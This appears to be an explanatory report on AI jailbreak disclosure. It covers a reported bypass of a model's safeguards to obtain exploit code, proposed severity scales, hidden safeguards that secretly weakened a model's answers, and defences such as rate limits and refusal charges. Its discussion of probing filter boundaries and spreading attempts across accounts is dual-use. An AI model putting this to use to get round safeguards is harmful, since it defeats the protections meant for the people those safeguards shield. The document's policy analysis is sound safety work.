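| Repair | Training data and error rates | The repaired filter, to attack again | Whether a fix is in place, and since when |

Anthropic also varied which model testers attacked. They attacked Fable 5 itself in a private competition, and the weaker Opus 4.8, behind the same classifier and a similar probe, in a public one that had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June. Anyone who got through in the public competition gained access only to the weaker model. But a probe reads the internal activations of the model it guards, so a failure of the Opus probe may not carry over to Fable 5. In an earlier bounty, Anthropic had people attack classifiers it hadn't yet deployed, which gave it a chance to find weaknesses before release.

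Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that people outside these programmes often have nowhere to report a finding. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for biological and chemical dangers, but testers must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept grading against criteria they can't see. Anthropic's channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have settled the timing with Anthropic.

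Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper once emailed SpaceXAI a jailbreak that worked across many harmful topics and received only an automated reply. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and would benefit from better reporting channels, but the complaint is believable. A tester who hears nothing can't tell whether the developer fixed the fault, rejected the report or never read it.

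### The Amazon report

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it past its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department.

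Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, so if every company had to recall a model over one such weakness, new releases would stop.

Anthropic then tested other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. An official on 12 June still had reason to be cautious, because the underlying model was the strongest at cyberattacks that Anthropic had ever tested, and a small gap in its safeguards might have been part of a larger one.

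On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day with the classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic didn't say how much more often, or how well the classifier handles related techniques, so its announcement gives a figure for only the first row of the repair table.

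The trade-off looks poor given Anthropic's own account of the technique. Anthropic had concluded that it gave access only to routine defensive work inside the filter's safety margin, yet trained the filter to block that work. The retrained filter therefore blocks harmless requests from engineers, and if Anthropic is right, the change prevented little harm. It did help resolve a dispute with a government that had no agreed way to judge how serious the finding was.

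### Four criteria for severity

Anthropic proposed such a way on 30 June, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools or models can already do it | It greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | For how many different offensive tasks does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
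| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It takes specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

In July Anthropic published an early draft of a full scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity. The sum of the four scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous enough by itself, no fix is near, or the finding becomes worse in combination with others.

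The capability score depends on the date. Anthropic imagines a model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming nothing else could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output from the same model rates CJS-0.

By that logic, the Amazon finding would rate at or near the bottom, since weaker models could do everything it showed. This explanation is more useful to an official than "someone bypassed the safeguards" because it identifies the claim that matters, that attackers gain nothing new. A second laboratory can check that claim by running the same tasks on other models. If the official had received the rating and the comparison tests on 12 June, asking for a repair might have seemed enough. But the tests took time, and the company with the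 most to lose would have done the scoring.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but point out that developers have a reason to understate severity. They want an independent expert to hear appeals against a developer's rating, with published counts of how often company leaders overrule the expert.

Another weakness of the criterion is that if every developer's model leaks the same dangerous help, each developer can call its own leak harmless because the others leak too. The scale compares one jailbreak with the tools already available, so it can't show that those tools have together become too dangerous.

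The total also hides differences that should change the response. Two points for capability gain and none for discoverability give the same total as one point for each. In the first case the developer has time, if the tester keeps quiet. In the second, attackers may already have the technique. Whoever decides on a response should see all four scores.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as modelled on CVSS, the standard score for ordinary software flaws. It has no comparable status yet. It covers only cybersecurity, and in August Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling on other developers to join the work. Rival scores also exist. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme, uses

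score = 10 × (0.25 · V + 0.15 · M + 0.3 · T + 0.3 · D)

Here V is the share of tested developers affected, M the share of models, T how well the technique transfers between subjects, and D how dangerous the output is, each from 0 to 1. A technique that works on every model and subject but produces nothing dangerous scores 7.0. One that produces the most dangerous output on any subject, but affects only one developer in five and one model in ten, scores 6.65. Anthropic's draft avoids ranking the harmless technique higher, because it rates a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new as CJS-0, however widely it works.

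### Hidden safeguards, and why Anthropic made them visible

Three days before the export-control order, Fable 5 had caused a different dispute. Its 319-page system card revealed that the model would deliberately give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Users got a notice when a cybersecurity or biology request was blocked, but not when the model's help was weakened. These interventions worked by altering the prompt or adjusting the model itself.

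*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. They would be rare overall, but perhaps not for the organisations affected. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and received all the interventions, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened responses. The true figure was probably lower, because heavy users send more than their share of traffic.

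Objections came within hours. Goldman quotes several:

- Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a tool for his work in an underhand way.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly.
- Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power.
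- Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, feared for medical research that depends on AI.

On 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic reversed the policy and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and operators would receive a reason. The company warned that "users may experience more false positives as we refine these classifiers". It kept the restriction itself, arguing that foreign adversaries could otherwise use Claude to erode the American lead in AI chips and software (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

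There is a serious case for hiding a safeguard. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard until they find its boundary, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a much narrower target, so it can be released earlier and with very few false positives. On this view, secrecy mainly benefits honest users, because the alternative is a wider filter that blocks more of them.

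The case against secretly weakening answers is that it can mislead the same users. An engineer who is refused knows to look elsewhere, but one who receives a weakened answer may build on it. A researcher could drop a promising method because the code used to test it was deliberately flawed. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert calls a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". He accepts that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, and asks why AI research didn't get a visible filter too.

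The objectors have the better argument, because hiding the safeguard also hid its mistakes, so outsiders could not test the claim that it made very few. Most of the people the safeguard might affect by mistake also did not know it existed, although anyone determined enough to read the system card did.

The drawback of visibility may have been temporary, as Anthropic predicted. By September, it listed frontier AI development among the areas where it measures low volumes of false positives. Few people make such requests, though, so a low volume doesn't necessarily mean a low rate.

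### Telling honest users more than attackers

Even when users can see that something was blocked, designers still have to decide how much to explain. The exact rule, the passage that raised the score and the distance from the threshold could help the engineer with the login code, but they could also help an intruder. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations which help honest users recover from a block can also help attackers, though careful wording reduces the problem.

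One remedy is to **give the public general reasons and verified testers full ones**. The engineer learns the policy area and a next step, while a verified tester learns the layer, rule and version. This approach is only as reliable as the verification, which excludes skilled people who have no employer to vouch for them and makes verified accounts worth stealing. The developer should therefore show full reasons only for tests it has agreed to, and log who reads those reasons.

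**Delayed disclosure** suits findings about the filter as a whole. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting testers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the fault or a deadline has passed, and tell governments and other affected developers sooner. The deadline stops a developer from burying a finding. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house, like the one that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

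*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) suggests that the published version include overall results, system versions, broad categories of attack, scoring methods, uncertainty and sanitised examples. It recommends that publishers consider whether a detail only documents a weakness or makes it materially easier to exploit. Delaying disclosure protects nobody if the weakness is in a model with public weights, because the developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded. Delay also doesn't help the engineer, who needs a reason today.

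**Limits on repeated queries** reduce what an attacker can learn by trial and error. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker has about a 10% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and about a 95% chance in 300. A limit of ten attempts per account therefore greatly hinders an attacker with one account, but hardly hinders one with thirty. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance than these figures. Limits also affect honest users. If the filter wrongly blocks a fifth of an engineer's security questions, the engineer reaches ten blocks after about 50 questions. The notice advises users to reword blocked requests, but doing so looks much like probing. Slowing an account down is safer than suspending it, at least until someone has looked at the requests.

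The most unusual remedy is **charging for refused requests**. Anthropic bills operators for requests refused before any output if they concern biology or frontier AI development, or try to extract the model's internal reasoning. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it chose these areas because they have few false positives. Anthropic would not charge for the blocked login code request, but the request would still count towards the operator's usage limits. If a filter stops an answer partway through, the operator pays for the request and the partial answer, whatever the area.

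The charge is small for short prompts. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), the 412-token request in Anthropic's documentation would cost less than half a cent. Ten thousand refusals of that size would cost about $41, which a well-funded attacker would barely notice. A biologist who uploads 100,000 tokens of research papers and is wrongly refused pays a dollar for the refused request, then pays again for the fallback model's answer.

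Charging also gives the developer income from its own mistakes, which weakens its reason to fix them. Refunding the charge when a reviewer finds that a block was a false positive would remove that income and give wrongly refused users a reason to report the block.
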